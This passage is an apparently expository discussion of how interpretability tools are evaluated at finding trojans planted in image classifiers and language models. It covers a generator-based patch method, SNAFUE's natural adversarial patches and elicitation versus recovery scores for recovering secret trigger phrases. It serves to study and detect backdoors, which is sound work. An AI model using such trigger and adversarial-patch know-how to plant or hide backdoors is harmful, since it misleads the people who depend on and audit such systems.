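Here $G_\theta(y)$ is the patch that a generator with weights $\theta$ draws from the code $y$, $\tau$ is a random transformation, $x \oplus \tau(\cdot)$ means pasting the patch into a photograph $x$ at a random place, and $P_c$ is the probability of the target class. The new method changes the weights of the generator instead of the code:

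$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\left[\log P_c\big(x \oplus \tau(G_\theta(y))\big)\right]$$

Because the method averages over $y$, patches from random codes should all tend to work. After training, generating a patch from a new code takes almost no computation. The method therefore returns a distribution, and users can sample and screen as many patches from it as they like.

Such a distribution need not cover all the patches that work. An average can't exceed its largest term, so a generator that drew the single best patch for every code would maximize this objective. Because the formula doesn't reward variety, any that remains comes from the original generator, from other terms in the objective and from stopping before the patches become alike. Zhou and colleagues' distribution differs because its objective penalizes moving away from natural images as a whole.

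A whole distribution of images can miss the planted cause. The fine-tuned generator helped people more than the single-patch method on seven of the 12 trojans, including the strawberry, where 69% were right instead of 10%. But for the fork, 98% of people were right with the single-patch method and only 1% with the generator. Guessing would be right about 12% of the time, so the generator's images must have misled people by looking more like one of the wrong options.

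Those pictures count as failures in the survey whether or not they work. If a patch that doesn't look like a fork reliably makes the network output "cicada", the fork's target class, it reveals a genuine fault that a user trying to fix the network would want to know about. Scoring by likeness to the planted trigger can therefore undercount valid findings. The multiple-choice format can overcount them, because it's easier to pick a fork from eight options than to name it from a strange picture. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, so they may be easier to find than real faults.

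### Triggers that nobody planted

SNAFUE shows that a network can have many triggers that nobody planted. It starts with synthetic patches from the generator method, then searches 265,457 natural image patches for those that produce similar activations near the end of the network. It tests the 300 closest and keeps the ten that raise the target class's probability most when pasted into photographs. The search leaves out patches to which the network already assigns a high probability of being in the target class.

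Casper and colleagues applied SNAFUE to a ResNet-18 with nothing planted in it. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they looked for natural image patches that would make the network mistake photographs of that class for each of the five classes it most often confuses with it. SNAFUE found at least one patch that worked on at least one photograph in all but one of these 5,000 pairs. Patches showing cats made the network classify photocopiers as printers and envelopes as cartons, and patches showing small children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles.

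The success rates are much lower when a patch must work on at least half of the photographs instead of at least one. Of the 50,000 natural patches that SNAFUE found, 6.9% changed the label to the target class that often, compared with 10.4% of control patches cut from the centre of photographs of the target class. Pasting in part of the target object, such as a piece of a printer onto a photocopier, was therefore more reliable than using SNAFUE's patches. For less similar classes, such as turning clothing into vehicles and street signs, only 1 of 1,000 patches worked on at least half of the photographs.

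An input that changes a network's classification doesn't always reveal the cause, even when it is an ordinary photograph. One set of patches made pictures of redbones get classified as vizslas, another breed of brown hunting dog. The patches contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and the researchers couldn't tell which of these mattered. In another case, the patches that made hippopotamuses get classified as Indian elephants showed African elephants, which a user would have guessed.

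### Two scores for one search

In text, the gap between elicitation and recovery can be even wider. Suppose someone trains a language model to print a certain sentence after each of ten secret phrases, and a tool searches for strings of text that make the model print it. One can score the result in two ways:

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{\text{returned strings that work}}{\text{returned strings}}, \qquad \text{recovery} = \frac{\text{secret phrases found}}{\text{secret phrases}}$$

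If the tool returns 50 strings that all work, and one of them is a planted secret phrase, elicitation is 100% and recovery is 10%. This result wouldn't be surprising, because Melamed and colleagues found unreadable prompts that lead to much the same continuations as readable ones. A search that stops at the first working string may therefore not find a planted phrase.

Each score can be misleading alone. Someone who has to block the unwanted sentence needs to know about all 50 strings, but the recovery score counts only one. Someone who has to find out what the model was trained to do learns little from 49 unintelligible strings, yet the elicitation score makes the tool look completely successful. The recovery score also depends on how closely a string must match. If the secret phrase is "blue harbour" and the tool returns "blue port", a rule that requires identical words counts this as a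 miss, though a person would probably accept it.

Testing the returned strings on a copy of the model from before the secret training would help interpret both scores. If a string works on both models, its effect does not depend on the planted phrases. When a string works only on the trained model, the training caused its effect, perhaps because the string resembles a secret phrase in a way that only the model responds to. Testers can make the same comparison for images if they keep the original network. The comparison separates old faults from new ones, but the new ones can include unintended side effects of the training.

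The score should suit the intended use, and a benchmark has to state which score it reports. A tool meant to find as many failures as possible should have a high elicitation score and varied results, because 50 near copies of one string are hardly more useful than one. A tool meant to discover what someone did to a model should have a high recovery score. Comparing one tool's elicitation score with another's recovery score doesn't show which tool is better.

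### Predictions that can fail

Morcos and Leavitt argued in 2020 that interpretability research relies too much on pictures that seem convincing and too little on claims that a result could refute. They consider it a weak finding that an input with certain qualities maximally activates a unit, because this shows that something exists but not that it matters for what the network does. A stronger objection applies to activation maximisation, because any continuous function reaches a maximum if each pixel has a lower and an upper limit. A maximally activating image therefore exists for every unit, even in a network with random weights, so merely producing one can't count against any hypothesis about the unit.

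They illustrate the alternative with neurons that respond selectively to some feature, such as curves, and strengthen one claim in steps.

| Claim | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work | "Foundation" is too vague to test |
| If selectivity is important, selective neurons should exist | They could exist without being important |
| If selectivity is necessary for accuracy, switching off selective neurons should lower accuracy | Doesn't compare single neurons with groups |
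| Switching off neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity | Can fail in several informative ways |

The strongest version also includes the rival hypothesis that networks represent features in combinations of neurons. If so, switching off such a combination should do more damage than switching off single neurons.

Finding a feature in a network does not show that the network needs it. Many studies had correctly reported neurons that respond mainly to one class, but these reports encouraged the false conclusion that networks need such selectivity. Morcos and Leavitt trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity and found that the selectivity was largely unnecessary and that reducing it could even improve performance.

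SNAFUE found that a patch showing a cat can make a network mistake photocopiers for printers. This can be tested in a similar way, by predicting that new photographs of cats will change the label more often than equally large photographs of dogs or plain grey squares. If dogs work equally well, the cause may be fur or animals in general. If grey squares do too, the cat is irrelevant. A prediction that "something cat-like" will cause the mistake would be too vague, because almost any result could be called cat-like. A prediction that some patch showing a cat will cause it cannot fail, because the search has already found one. Predicting only that new photographs of cats will work is better, but they might work just because covering part of a photocopier with anything makes it look like a printer.

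The photographs have to be new because SNAFUE reports its success rate on the same photographs of photocopiers that it used to choose its ten patches. Choosing the best ten of 300 this way favours patches that did well by chance as well as patches that are effective. The control patches, made from pieces of the target class, were selected the same way, so the comparison between 6.9% and 10.4% is fair, but both rates may be higher than they would be on other photographs.

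For the redbones and vizslas, the candidate causes lead to different predictions. Patches of grass without a dog should work if the cause is the grass, and patches of brown dogs on a white background should work if it is the animal. Testing both kinds would reveal more about the cause than producing another ten mixed patches. Testing predictions on new images also lets testers score tools on faults that nobody planted. After seeing a tool's pictures, each participant would write down what effect she expects new images to have. The testers would then count how many of these predictions come true and compare the result with that of people who saw ordinary photographs or nothing.
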